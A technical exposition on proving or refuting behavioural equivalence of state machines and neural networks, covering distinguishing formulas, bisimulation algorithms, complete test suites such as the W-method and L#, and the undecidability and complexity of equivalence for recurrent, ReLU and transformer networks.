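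The saving comes from the underlying refinement algorithm. When a block B splits, the algorithm picks a part S with at most half of B's states and uses only S to look for further splits. Each time a state lands in S, its block has at least halved, so with a million states this can happen to any one state only about twenty times. The algorithm also keeps a formula for each block that is true of exactly the states in it. After B splits, the states with steps into B are grouped by whether they can step into S, the rest of B, or both. If δ is the formula for S, the states that can't step into S get the extra condition ¬◇δ, where ◇ is an observation without an action label.

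The algorithm also works for many kinds of system, including deterministic automata, weighted systems and Markov chains, which move between states at random. For labelled Markov chains, the earlier method took time of roughly n⁴. Formulas for these chains can include probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.5, the next state is one that is certain to continue". The journal version, *Quasilinear-Time Computation of Generic Modal Witnesses for Behavioural Inequivalence* (2022), does not yet cover transition systems with action labels, such as a(b+c) and ab+ac, in full formality, but it says the extension is expected to work.

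These speeds depend on letting formulas share parts. Suppose φ0 is tt and φk+1 = ⟨a⟩φk ∧ ⟨b⟩φk. Thirty such definitions fit on a page, but φ30 has about two billion observations when written out. For some systems, every distinguishing formula is exponentially large when written out.

### Why the smallest formula is hard to find

Cleaveland called his formulas minimal because replacing any part with tt would destroy the distinction. In *Computing minimal distinguishing Hennessy-Milner formulas is NP-hard, but variants are tractable*, Martens and Groote (2023) show that a formula can meet this condition without being the shortest. In one of their examples, a state s0 allows two a-steps in a row and also allows b, while s1 allows only a single a-step. The formula ⟨a⟩⟨a⟩tt distinguishes them and meets the condition, but ⟨b⟩tt also distinguishes them and is half as long.

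They prove that finding the formula with the fewest observations is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for it would also solve the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables makes every clause in a list true. For any such list of clauses, they construct two processes, s and t:

1. Both begin with the action init. Each later step sets the next variable to true or false. After the last variable, some branches allow an action called false and others stop.
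2. After init, s either enters a branch that always allows false at the end or one that never does.
3. After init, t either enters the branch that never allows false or picks one clause. In the branch for a clause, false is possible at the end only if the chosen values make that clause untrue.
4. The process s can therefore end any assignment with false, while t can do so only if the assignment breaks some clause. A trace that s has and t lacks is an assignment that satisfies every clause.

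Setting p1 true, p2 false and p3 true satisfies both of the clauses "not p1 or not p2" and "p2 or p3", so only s can perform init, make these three choices and then perform false. With k variables, such a trace gives a formula with k + 2 observations, which is five here. Martens and Groote show that any distinguishing formula this small must come from such a trace.

A larger formula is easy to write by choosing any satisfying assignment for each clause and combining the resulting traces with ∧ after ⟨init⟩. In the example, this takes nine observations. It is difficult to replace these separate assignments with a single one that satisfies all the clauses.

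The problem becomes tractable if we minimise depth, the largest number of observations nested inside one another, instead of the total number of observations. Martens and Groote run refinement so that round k separates exactly the states that some formula of depth k distinguishes. Their algorithm uses these rounds to build a formula of minimum depth in polynomial time. It can also find one with the fewest nested negations among the formulas of that depth.

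Even the smallest depth can be large. In one family of examples, state xi can take exactly i a-steps before it stops. Separating xn from xn−1 takes n nested observations, because both states can take n−1 a-steps and only xn can take another.

In a more realistic test, Martens and Groote compared a 188,568-state model of the link layer of IEEE 1394, the FireWire standard, with five copies, each missing one randomly chosen transition. For the first copy, their formula had 69 observations, a depth of 64 and no negations. Over ten runs, Cleaveland's method produced formulas with up to 1,355 observations, a depth of up to 891 and up to 886 nested negations. Both programs had already trimmed their formulas to meet Cleaveland's condition, so most of the difference came from the choice of splits.

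### Which observer can notice the difference

A distinguishing formula also indicates what an observer must be able to do to notice a difference. Bisping uses this to find the weakest observers who can. In his game, an attacker tries to show that a process p differs from every process in a set Q, and a defender tries to prevent it. The attacker's moves build a formula:

- To add an observation ⟨a⟩, the attacker moves p along an a-step, and Q becomes the set of all states that its members can reach by an a-step.
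- To add a conjunction, the attacker lets the defender choose one member of Q and then attacks that member alone.
- To add a negation, the attacker swaps the two sides.

If Q becomes empty, the attacker can win, because p has done something that nothing in Q could match.

Suppose p is ab+ac and Q contains only a(b+c). The attacker performs a, moving p to the state that allows only b, and Q becomes the state that allows both b and c. The attacker then swaps sides and performs c, which the other state can't match. These moves correspond to the formula ⟨a⟩¬⟨c⟩tt. Checking the negation requires an observer who notices when a process refuses c, as van Glabbeek's observer with switches can. The formula ⟨a⟩(⟨b⟩tt ∧ ⟨c⟩tt) has no negation, but checking it requires an observer who can see, for example from lamps, that b and c are both available.

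The attacker has a budget with six entries. Three of them limit how deeply the attacker can nest observations, conjunctions and negations. The other three limit the depth of observations in a conjunction's deepest positive part, its other positive parts and its negated parts. Each standard equivalence corresponds to a budget. For example, the budget for trace equivalence allows unlimited observations but no conjunctions or negations. Bisping's algorithm computes the minimal budgets with which the attacker wins. An equivalence distinguishes the processes exactly when its budget is at least as large as one of these in every entry, so a single run determines which equivalences in the spectrum distinguish them.

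A formula of the same shape as ⟨a⟩¬⟨c⟩tt expresses the difference in progress between Peterson's algorithm and its specification. After an internal step, one of the two users may be unable to enter the critical section. Tests without negation will not detect this difference.

The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of processes. This is about as good as possible, because the algorithm also decides trace equivalence, which is PSPACE-hard. Still, the budgets made small cases practical. In an earlier version of the method, the game for the Peterson example alone had 266,973 positions, and the program ran out of memory.

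### What makes a witness useful to a person

Programs that learn an unknown machine by experiment rely on replaying witnesses. Wißmann and colleagues describe how the learning algorithm L# keeps the words that have separated two states and reuses them. Because the two states respond differently to such a word, replaying it on a new state always rules out at least one of them as a match.

Replay is less conclusive when the observer can't see outputs directly. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) considers testers of autonomous systems who have only noisy measurements of a controller's discrete outputs. Two different outputs can then give overlapping readings, so one replay may not show which output occurred.

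Branching also makes a witness harder to check by observing runs. A single run in which ab+ac refuses c after a confirms that ⟨a⟩¬⟨c⟩tt is true of ab+ac. Confirming that the formula is false of a(b+c) requires showing that c is possible after every a-step, and runs alone can't guarantee that the observer has seen them all. Someone with the full transition table can check both claims quickly.

A witness is also easier to understand without irrelevant steps. The sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 separates R from V, but half of its inputs are unnecessary. An engineer can delete inputs one at a time, putting back any that are needed to preserve the difference, until only 1, 1, 1 is left.

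Formulas can be valid, and as simple as possible, and still explain little. Martens and Groote have a second family of examples in which separating two states takes n nested negations. For n = 3 the formula is:

⟨a⟩¬⟨a⟩¬⟨a⟩¬⟨a⟩tt

In words, some a-step leads to a state where every a-step leads to a state with an a-step to a dead end. A program can verify this quickly, and no formula with fewer nested negations distinguishes the two systems, but most readers would struggle to say what the systems do differently.

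Even 111 doesn't show which rule V follows. V might output "no" after three 1s in a row, after three 1s in total, or whenever the third input is 1. In two more tests, V outputs "ok" after 1101, which rules out the second rule, and after 001, which rules out the third. But the claim that V outputs "no" exactly when three 1s have arrived in a row covers infinitely many words, so no finite list of tests can prove it without a limit on the number of V's states.

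## How can sameness be proved in finitely many steps?

A finite proof that two policies are the same needs some knowledge about them beyond matching runs, which alone never prove sameness. If we can read both machines' internal states, we can look for a relation that every step preserves, as we did for R and W. A tester who sees only outputs can use a complete test suite, a finite set of input words that every machine with different behaviour fails. Such a suite exists only if the tester can limit in advance what the unknown machine might be, usually by bounding its number of states.

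### Building a relation pair by pair

We found the bisimulation for R and W by adding missing pairs by hand, and a program can do the same. Bonchi and Pous (2013), in *Checking NFA equivalence with bisimulations up to congruence*, describe a simple version that keeps a relation and a to-do list:

1. Put the pair of starting states on the list.
2. Take a pair off the list. If the relation already contains it, move on to the next pair.
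3. Compare the outputs of the two states. If they differ, stop, because the machines differ.
4. Otherwise, add the pair to the relation and put its successor pair for each input on the list.
5. When the list is empty, the relation is a bisimulation.

White-box access matters in the second step. On R and W, the program finishes after three pairs because it detects that r and w0 have recurred. An observer who sees only "ok" can't tell whether W has returned to an old state or entered a new one.

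The relation can contain as many pairs as the product of the two machines' sizes. For example, suppose a machine U always answers "ok" and counts 1s modulo two, with states u0 and u1. W counts 1s modulo three, so W and U first return to their starting states together after six 1s, and the program collects six pairs.

An algorithm by John Hopcroft and Richard Karp stops earlier. It skips a pair not only when the relation contains it but also when the pair follows from others, given that sameness is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. On W and U it adds these pairs:

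1. w0 and u0
2. w1 and u1
3. w2 and u0
4. w0 and u1

The next pair is w1 and u0. The algorithm has already matched w1 with u1, u1 with w0, and w0 with u0, so it skips this pair and finishes with four pairs instead of six. Each pair it adds merges two groups of matched states, so it always adds fewer pairs than there are states in total. The difference between the two methods grows quickly with the number of states. For counters modulo 1,000 and 1,001, the simple program needs 1,001,000 pairs and Hopcroft and Karp's algorithm needs 2,000.

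The four pairs form a *bisimulation up to equivalence* because outputs agree in every pair and every step leads to a pair that follows from these four. They are not a full bisimulation, since input 1 takes w0 and u1 to a pair that is missing. They still prove equivalence because the set of all pairs that follow from them is a bisimulation. A chain of the original pairs links the two states in each pair of this larger set. Outputs agree along the chain, and after any input a new chain links the successors.

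Some shortcuts are unsafe. For example, a rule that let us skip any pair would "prove" that R and V are the same after one comparison of outputs. Bonchi and Pous give a general condition that excludes such rules. Suppose that every pair in one relation has equal outputs and always steps to a pair in a second relation. If we apply a safe rule to both relations, the same must be true of the two resulting relations. Adding pairs to the starting relation must also never remove pairs from the result.

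### Using the way states are built

We can skip even more checks when each state is a set of simpler states. In a nondeterministic automaton, an input can lead to several states, and the automaton accepts a word if at least one path ends in an accepting state. To compare two such automata, we can treat each set of states as one state of a deterministic machine, but n states give up to 2ⁿ sets. The union of two sets accepts exactly the words that at least one of them accepts. So if we have matched X with X′ and Y with Y′, we can match X ∪ Y with X′ ∪ Y′ without further checks. Adding this rule to the previous ones gives *bisimulation up to congruence*.

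Bonchi and Pous (2015), in *Hacking Nondeterminism with Induction and Coinduction*, give a small example. One automaton has states x, y and z, of which x and y accept. Its only input takes x to both y and z, y to x, and z to y. The other automaton has a single accepting state u with a loop. From x, the sets of possible states are {x}, {y, z}, {x, y} and then {x, y, z} forever, so Hopcroft and Karp's algorithm matches four sets with u. The new rule needs only the first two matches:

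1. In {x, y}, replace x by u, which gives {u, y}.
2. Replace u by {y, z}, which gives {y, z} again because y is already there.
3. The set {y, z} matches u, so {x, y} does too.

The program can stop here without constructing {x, y, z}. For some families of automata, this saves an exponential amount of work over earlier algorithms that were also designed to avoid building all the subsets. In bad cases, the program still visits exponentially many subsets.

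### Relations between networks

Networks have far too many states to list, but a formula can sometimes define the relation. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, uses a definition of a machine that allows any set of states, so it covers both finite automata and recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores what it needs in a list of numbers, h. With x as the numbers that represent the next token, a simple version computes

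h′ = σ(Ah + Bx), output = Ch,

where A, B and C are matrices of weights and σ applies the same function to each number separately.

Suppose an engineer reorders the hidden units. Let P be the matrix that performs the reordering and P⁻¹ the one that undoes it. The new network starts from the reordered list and has weights PAP⁻¹, PB and CP⁻¹. The relation pairs every h with Ph, and its check takes two lines:

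1. The outputs agree, since CP⁻¹Ph = Ch.
2. After input x, the new network's state is σ(PAP⁻¹Ph + PBx) = σ(P(Ah + Bx)) = Pσ(Ah + Bx) = Ph′, which is the partner of h′.

We can move P outside σ in the last line because σ treats every position alike. The relation has infinitely many pairs, but this one calculation covers all of them and therefore every input sequence.

The argument is slightly different for a language model that takes the whole text as input at each step. Its state is the text, so the natural relation pairs each text with itself, and we have to prove that the two networks compute the same distribution from every text. We can do this layer by layer, by showing that if the activations entering a layer match, the activations leaving it match too.

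Merging an adapter into a model is a simple case. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning trains while the original weights stay fixed. In the common low-rank form, a layer with weight matrix M computes Mx + FGx, where F and G are the adapter's two thin matrices. If the layer has 4,096 inputs and outputs, M has about 16.8 million entries and a rank-8 adapter has 65,536. Engineers often merge the adapter by replacing M with M + FG, which avoids the extra computation when the model runs. Since (M + FG)x = Mx + FGx, the merged layer gives the same result for every x. If this holds for every layer with an adapter, the merged and unmerged models are the same, apart from rounding. Both differ from the model before fine-tuning unless the adapter has no effect.

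### A model split across thousands of machines

Large models need so much computation that engineers split each training step across many processors. If two processors each compute half of a sum and get 3 and 4, they must exchange results so that both continue with 7. If the exchange is missing, training continues with wrong numbers, often with no obvious sign of a problem. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports 79 bugs in how three training frameworks split up the work. Comparing numerical results is a weak check because splitting a sum changes the rounding, so small errors can be mistaken for rounding differences.

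Their tool, TrainVerify, compares the plan for the split computation with the model as written for a single device. It proves that the two compute the same results for every possible input, including the gradients that training uses to update the weights. The proof needs no full-scale training run and proceeds in stages:

1. A record from the training framework says how each array in the single-device model corresponds to pieces on different processors. The pieces may be copies, sections to join or partial sums to add.
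2. The tool cuts both computations into matching stages.
3. For each stage, it assumes that the incoming pieces fit together as recorded. The automated theorem prover Z3 then checks that the outgoing pieces do so as well.
4. The conclusion of one stage is the assumption of the next, so the stages together cover the whole training step.

The record corresponds to the relation in a bisimulation proof, and the third step checks that the computation preserves it. Because each stage's assumption is known in advance, the tool can check many stages in parallel.

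A single stage may still contain millions of variables. But many operations apply the same formula at every position, so the tool replaces large arrays with small ones. When it shrinks a matrix multiplication, it keeps at least two terms in each sum so that the smaller version still includes addition. Lu and colleagues prove that equivalence for the small arrays implies equivalence for the original ones.

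On one 32-core machine, Lu and colleagues' tool took 8.0 hours to verify a plan for training the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 8,192 processors. It took 9.0 hours to verify a plan for training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 processors. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs in plans for a smaller Llama model, and the tool caught every one within a minute. When a stage fails, the tool returns values for which the two computations disagree, so a failed proof can produce a witness.

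The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding, and it doesn't cover errors in the low-level programs that carry out the plan. Some plans take shortcuts, such as limiting which parts of the model a token can reach so that processors exchange less data. The user can have the tool replace such a shortcut with the exact computation, but the proof then applies to the replacement, not to what actually runs.

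Other tools compare different implementations of the same model. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes three, Aerify, Entangle and Scalify, that search for a chain of algebraic rewrites from one computation to the other. The paper's own method compares implementations in different software frameworks and looks for new rewrite rules during the proof.

In all these cases, both networks come from the same design, which suggests an obvious relation to try. Training provides no such relation between a fine-tuned model and its original, and a distilled student may have a different number of layers from its teacher. Finding a relation between two arbitrary networks, or ruling one out, can be computationally infeasible.

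### Proof by testing

No finite set of tests can detect every machine that behaves differently from the reference. If the longest test has N inputs, some machine copies the reference for N inputs and behaves differently afterwards (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024, *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*). A tester must therefore choose a *fault domain*, the set of machines that the unknown machine might be. A test suite is complete for that domain if every machine in it that passes all the tests behaves like the reference.

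The usual domain contains all machines with at most m states. Suppose we know that a variant of R has at most four states. R has one state, so the two machines have at most five in total, and by Moore's bound any difference appears within three inputs. If the variant answers "ok" throughout all eight words of length three, it behaves the same as R. The tester has to read the answer after every input and restart the variant before each word.

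All eight words are necessary. For each one, we can build a four-state machine that works like a combination lock. The machine for 101 moves forward one state on each correct input, returns to the first state on a wrong one, and answers "no" forever once it reaches the fourth state. Among the eight words, only 101 produces a "no", so a tester who left it out would accept this machine. Moore described locks of this kind in 1956.

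For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same argument requires testing 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ words. At a million words per second, this would take about four years. If the variant could have ten states, the tester would need to use words of length nine, and there are about 2 × 10⁴² of them.

### The W-method

R is an especially bad reference to test against, because its one state gives the tester nothing to recognise. When the reference has several states, the W-method can make use of them. M. P. Vasilevskii (1973) and T. S. Chow (1978) discovered it independently. It needs three ingredients:

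- A is a set of access words, one leading to each state of the reference. It includes the empty word and every beginning of its other words.
- W is a set of words that separates every two states of the reference.
- The number k says how many more states the unknown machine may have than the reference.

The test suite consists of all sequences of an access word, then a word of up to k + 1 inputs, then a word from W.

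We can use V as the reference. Its access words are the empty word, 1, 11 and 111. The single word 11 separates all four states if we read the answer before the first input and after each one:

| State | Answers on 11 |
|---|---|
| v0 | ok, ok, ok |
| v1 | ok, ok, no |
| v2 | ok, no, no |
| v3 | no, no, no |

If the unknown machine has at most four states, then k = 0. The method produces twelve words, and removing duplicates and prefixes of longer words leaves five: 011, 1011, 11011, 111011 and 111111. If the unknown machine gives V's answers on all five, the access words lead to four states that respond differently to 11, so it has no other states. The tests also apply both inputs from each state and use 11 to identify where each input leads. The machine must therefore be a copy of V. Moore's bound alone would have required all 64 words of length six.

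Extra states make the argument harder, since two states of the unknown machine may respond alike to W and still differ later. The method handles this by counting blocks, as in partition refinement:

1. Let n be the number of states in the reference. The access words lead the unknown machine to states with n different responses to W, so W splits its states into at least n blocks.
2. The machine has at most n + k states, so refinement can add at most k more blocks and finishes within k rounds.
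3. Two of its states are therefore the same if they agree on every word of up to k inputs followed by a word from W.
4. The suite applies these words after each access word, and again after each access word with one more input. This checks that every step leads to a state equivalent to the right one.

If p is the number of possible inputs, the number of words is at most

|A| · |W| · (1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ⁺¹).

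The next table gives this number with V as the reference. In the last column, V resets its count on each of the other 49,999 tokens.

| Extra states allowed | Words with 2 inputs | Words with 50,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 200,004 |
| 1 | 28 | about 10 billion |
| 2 | 60 | about 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 3 | 124 | about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |

The method is practical when there are no extra states. Lee and Yannakakis note in *Conformance Testing* that W never needs more than n − 1 words, each with at most n − 1 inputs. The whole suite then takes on the order of pn³ inputs, and Vasilevskii proved that some machines need that many. But each extra state multiplies the number of inputs by roughly p, which for a language model is the size of the vocabulary.

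The method also assumes that the tester can reliably return the machine to its starting state and that the machine doesn't change during the test. A tester can usually reset a language model by starting a new conversation. It is harder to ensure that a hosted model doesn't change, because its provider may update it at any time.

### Test suites in terms of apartness

Vaandrager and Melse judge completeness from the tree of observations that a test suite produces. Each node is a word that some test begins with, labelled with the reference's answer. Two nodes are apart if the tree contains a word after which their answers differ. For k = 0, their condition has two main parts. First, the tree must contain one node for each state of the reference, these nodes must all be apart from one another, and the suite must try every input from each. Second, any other node reached from one of these by a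 single input must be apart from all but one of them.

The five tests for V meet this condition. For example, the node reached by input 0 is apart from the nodes for 1, 11 and 111, so it can only match the start state. For larger k, the tree must extend further, and two nodes at different depths must either match the same state or be apart. Otherwise, a faulty machine could pass by answering correctly on the separating words the tester happened to use at each place. A program can find all apart pairs in time proportional to the square of the number of nodes.

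Apartness can be the wrong notion for a tester with noisy measurements like those described earlier, because co-transitivity can fail. The tester may be able to distinguish two outputs from each other but not distinguish either from a third. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* shows that standard test suites can miss faults in such settings, and it restores completeness by using separating words that meet a stronger condition.

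Vaandrager and Melse use their condition to extend what the same tests can prove. They argue that a tester usually can't sensibly assume that an unknown machine has only a few extra states, since one more yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. They instead assume that every state of the unknown machine can be reached by an access word followed by at most k inputs. A published model of the FreeBSD TCP server, which handles internet connections, has 55 states and 13 inputs. For k = 2, their assumption allows machines with up to 9,309 states, with the same number of tests as for two extra states. The W-method is complete for this larger set of machines, but three methods with smaller test suites, designed for the older assumption, are not always complete for it.

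This relaxes the limit on the number of extra states but still limits their depth. A variant of R that waits for twenty 1s belongs to the new domain only if k is at least 20, and the testing effort still grows exponentially with k.

### Learning a machine from its differences

A tester who doesn't have a description of the reference can try to learn one. In *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021) introduced L#, the learning algorithm mentioned earlier. It asks two kinds of question: what the unknown machine answers on a given word, and whether a proposed model is correct. If the model is wrong, the learner receives a word on which it fails. On V, the algorithm can go as follows:

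1. The learner tries inputs 0 and 1 and always sees "ok". It has no evidence of a second state, so it proposes a one-state model, which is R.
2. It asks whether R is correct and receives the word 111.
3. The states after 1, 11 and 111 are now apart from the start and from each other. For example, one more 1 gives "no" after 11 but "ok" after 1. The learner adds all three states to its model.
4. It then has to find out where the remaining inputs lead. After input 0, the machine might be back at the start or in the same state as after 1. The word 11 separates these two states, so the learner tries 011. The answer "ok" rules out the second possibility.
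5. Similar queries settle the remaining steps, and the learner proposes V.

The learner needed only one witness to get from R to V. In general, for a machine with n states and p inputs, L# needs at most on the order of pn² + n log ℓ word queries, where ℓ is the length of the longest counterexample. It also needs at most n − 1 questions about whether a model is correct. In experiments on network protocols and bank cards, with up to 66 states, it used between pn and 4pn word queries.

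With black-box access, however, nobody can directly answer whether a model is correct, so Vaandrager and colleagues used random testing instead in their experiments. A learned model might therefore be wrong, even though every difference the algorithm found between states is certain. If V's trigger were twenty 1s in a row, random tests would rarely find it, and L# would probably stop at R.

Checking proposed models is also the main practical obstacle. Vaandrager and colleagues cite a study of 202 software components at the chip-equipment maker ASML, in which learning succeeded for 134 within the time limit and this check was the bottleneck. Memory can be a problem too. Their prototype handled machines with hundreds of states but failed on one with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, whose observation tree would have needed about 25 million nodes.

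### Why a trained model gives no usable bound

A language model with a limited context has finitely many states, but too many for a complete test suite to be practical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts. A recurrent network that stores 1,000 16-bit numbers can have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁶. The number of tests in a complete suite grows exponentially with the number of states.

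Many of those states may behave alike. Two histories belong to the same group if every continuation gets the same response after both. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Marzouk uses to relate networks to automata, shows that the smallest possible machine has one state for each group. A trained model might have far fewer groups than there are texts. But to establish this, we would have to prove that many pairs of histories never lead to different behaviour, which is the kind of claim we wanted the bound to help us prove.

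Even a small hidden mechanism can delay a difference in behavior for a long time. A 20-bit counter can delay it for about a million inputs, and 20 bits is a tiny part of a large model's memory.

Other restrictions can take the place of a bound on states, such as knowing that the unknown policy is on a short list. If a company has released 100 versions of a model and a server must be running one of them, 99 histories are enough to confirm a claim about which one it is, provided the versions all behave differently and the tester can read exact probabilities. Each history separates the claimed version from one alternative. The sizes of the models don't matter, but the conclusion fails if the server is running something that isn't on the list.

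### When different functions disagree almost everywhere

Finitely many checks can prove two functions identical if the functions are known to belong to a suitably restricted class. For example, two polynomials in one variable of degree at most d are identical if they agree at d + 1 points, because their difference also has degree at most d, and a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d has at most d roots. Both (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 have degree two and give 1, 4 and 9 at x = 0, 1 and 2, so they agree everywhere. The proof needs the bound on the degree, because adding x(x − 1)(x − 2) to one of them leaves all three values unchanged but makes the two differ at every other point.

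A few random tests can give very strong evidence that two polynomials in several variables are equal. If each variable's value is chosen at random from a set of s numbers, then by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree at that point with probability at most d/s. With degree 10 and a million possible values, one test misses a difference with probability at most 1 in 100,000, and three independent tests all miss it with probability at most 10⁻¹⁵. This is not a proof, but the bound holds even if an adversary chose the polynomials before the test points were drawn.

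V's trigger can be written as a polynomial. For words of three inputs, if 0 stands for "ok" and 1 for "no", R's answer is always 0 and V's is the product x₁x₂x₃. On inputs of 0 and 1, these differ only at 111, one of eight points. If each variable could take any whole value from 0 to 999, they would differ at more than 99.7% of points. The chance of finding the trigger therefore depends heavily on which inputs the tester may try. A tester who can send a model only tokens can't do the equivalent of setting x₁ to 500.

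White-box access allows a tester to feed a network numbers that correspond to no token, but ordinary networks aren't low-degree polynomials. Many use the function relu(z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Three such units can form a narrow spike:

relu(x − a) − 2 relu(x − a − δ) + relu(x − a − 2δ)

This expression is zero except when x is between a and a + 2δ, where it forms a spike. Given any finite list of test values for x, we can place the spike in a gap between them and scale it to any height. Adding three hidden units can therefore change a network's behaviour without changing its output at any of the test values, so a limit on network size can't replace a limit on degree.

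## Can equivalence be decided for neural networks?

The weights of two networks determine whether they ever behave differently, but working out the answer from the weights can be impossible or impractically slow. No program can do it for every pair of recurrent networks with unlimited precision. Programs can do it for feedforward networks and for one simplified kind of transformer, but they would take far too long on some pairs. These results concern the hardest pairs of networks, so we also need to know how existing tools perform on ordinary ones.

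### Recurrent networks that run programs

The earlier proof that sameness is undecidable used a policy that runs an arbitrary program. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) shows that a fairly ordinary recurrent language model can do this too. The networks in the paper have one hidden layer of ReLU units and weights that are fractions. After each token, the network updates its hidden numbers and computes a score for every possible next token. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all.

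A small network can run a program that needs any amount of memory if its hidden numbers can have any number of digits. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved this in 1995 by designing a network with 886 hidden units that can simulate any Turing machine. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) outline the method in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. One hidden unit stores a stack of bits as the base-4 digits of a single number. To add a bit, the network divides the number by 4 and puts in a new first digit. Two such stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape.

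Chen and colleagues use this to reduce the halting problem to equivalence:

1. Take any program M and build a network that runs one step of M per token. The network computes a signal that is 1 at the step where M halts and 0 at every other step.
2. Give the network two possible next tokens, the letter a and an end marker. The score of a is always 0, and the score of the end marker is the signal.
3. While the signal is 0, both tokens have probability ½. If M halts, the end marker's probability rises to e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, at that step.
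4. Compare this network with a trivial one that always gives both tokens probability ½. The two are equivalent exactly when M never halts.

Equivalence is therefore undecidable for these networks too. If M halts after T steps, the witness is a text of T a's, and there is no computable limit on its length. Chen and colleagues also show that no program can compress every recurrent network of this kind to the smallest equivalent one, because the network above could shrink to one with no hidden units exactly when M never halts.

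Accepting a small tolerance can make the problem solvable. Marzouk and de la Higuera compare recurrent networks with finite automata and look for the text whose probability differs most between the two. When the network's probabilities for all finite texts add up to 1, a program can approximate this largest difference as closely as we like. For example, it can list texts until the list covers at least 99% of the probability under each model. Any text outside the list then has a probability of at most 0.01 under either model, so its two probabilities differ by at most 0.01.

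However, this measure gives very little weight to late differences. If M halts after 1,000 steps, the probability of the text with 1,000 a's changes by less than 10⁻³⁰¹. But if someone has already typed those 1,000 a's, the end marker's probability still jumps from 0.5 to 0.73.

Real computers store each number with a fixed number of bits, so Moore's bound applies and equivalence is decidable in principle. But even for two networks with two 16-bit hidden numbers each, the bound allows the first difference to appear as late as about 8.6 billion tokens into the input.

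### Feedforward networks

A feedforward network turns a fixed list of numbers into an output in a fixed number of layers, so it can't run a program indefinitely. If it uses ReLU, each hidden unit is either on, passing its input along, or off, giving 0. Once we fix which units are on in two networks, each network is a linear function, and linear programming can efficiently find the largest difference between them for that pattern. Checking every pattern always gives an answer, but two networks with 84 ReLU units between them have 2⁸⁴, or about 2 × 10²⁵, patterns.

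There may be no method that always decides equivalence quickly. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that finding an input on which two ReLU networks differ by at least ε is NP-complete. This means that a proposed input can be checked quickly, by running both networks on it, and that finding one is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

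A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Take the clauses "not p1 or not p2" and "p2 or p3", and let the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ range from 0 to 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Define a penalty

S = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + relu(1 − x₂ − x₃) + Σ (xᵢ − relu(2xᵢ − 1)).

For inputs of 0 and 1, the first term is positive when the first clause is false, and the second is positive when the second clause is false. Each term of the sum over i equals the smaller of xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ, so it is zero only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. A network that outputs relu(1 − S) therefore reaches 1 only on assignments that satisfy both clauses, such as 1, 0, 1. Finding an input where this network's output differs by at least 1 from that of a network that always outputs 0 solves the satisfiability problem. The same construction works for any list of clauses, and the size of the network grows only in proportion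 to the length of the list.

The proof by Teuber and colleagues instead starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any input to a single network satisfies given linear constraints on the network's input and output. Their second network contains a copy of the first and adds a term that is at least ε exactly where all the constraints hold. Deciding equivalence is therefore hard even when one network is a copy of the other with something added, which might also describe a model with an adapter.

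A single input on which two networks give different outputs proves that they differ, but nobody knows a proof method that always gives a short proof when they are equivalent. Such a method would also give a short proof for every list of clauses that no assignment satisfies, and whether such proofs always exist is an open question. P versus NP is also open, so nobody has ruled out a fast algorithm for deciding equivalence or satisfiability.

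Checking equivalence is still hard when two ReLU networks only need to give the same top answer. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding an input on which their top answers differ is also NP-complete.

### Transformers and enormous witnesses

Most language models are transformers. At each position in a text, a transformer scores other positions and collects information from them, a step called attention. Language models normally use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over many positions. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simpler version called unique hard attention, where each position copies information only from the highest-scoring position and a fixed rule breaks ties in favour of the leftmost or the rightmost. Their transformers accept or reject texts of any length,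 and two are equivalent if they accept the same texts.

They prove that deciding this equivalence is EXPSPACE-complete, even with fixed precision. The problem is at least as hard as any that a program can solve with an amount of memory exponential in the size of its input. Unlike NP-completeness, this rules out a polynomial-time algorithm whatever the answer to P versus NP. The proof uses a tiling puzzle:

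1. The puzzle asks for a grid of tiles, 2ᴺ columns wide and with any number of rows, in which touching edges match. The rows can represent the successive memory contents of a program with 2ᴺ memory cells, which makes these puzzles EXPSPACE-complete.
2. Write a proposed solution as a text, row by row, and put each tile's column number in front of it as N bits.
3. A transformer whose size is polynomial in N can check this text. It compares each column number and tile with the ones just before. To find the tile in the same column of the previous row, it attends to the most recent position with the same N bits.
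4. The transformer accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution. It is therefore equivalent to a transformer that rejects everything exactly when the puzzle has none.

With N = 20, for example, 20 bits can label about a million columns. The lookup in the third step depends on the tie-breaking rule. If every layer attends only backwards and breaks ties in favour of the leftmost position, deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one text is in a smaller complexity class.

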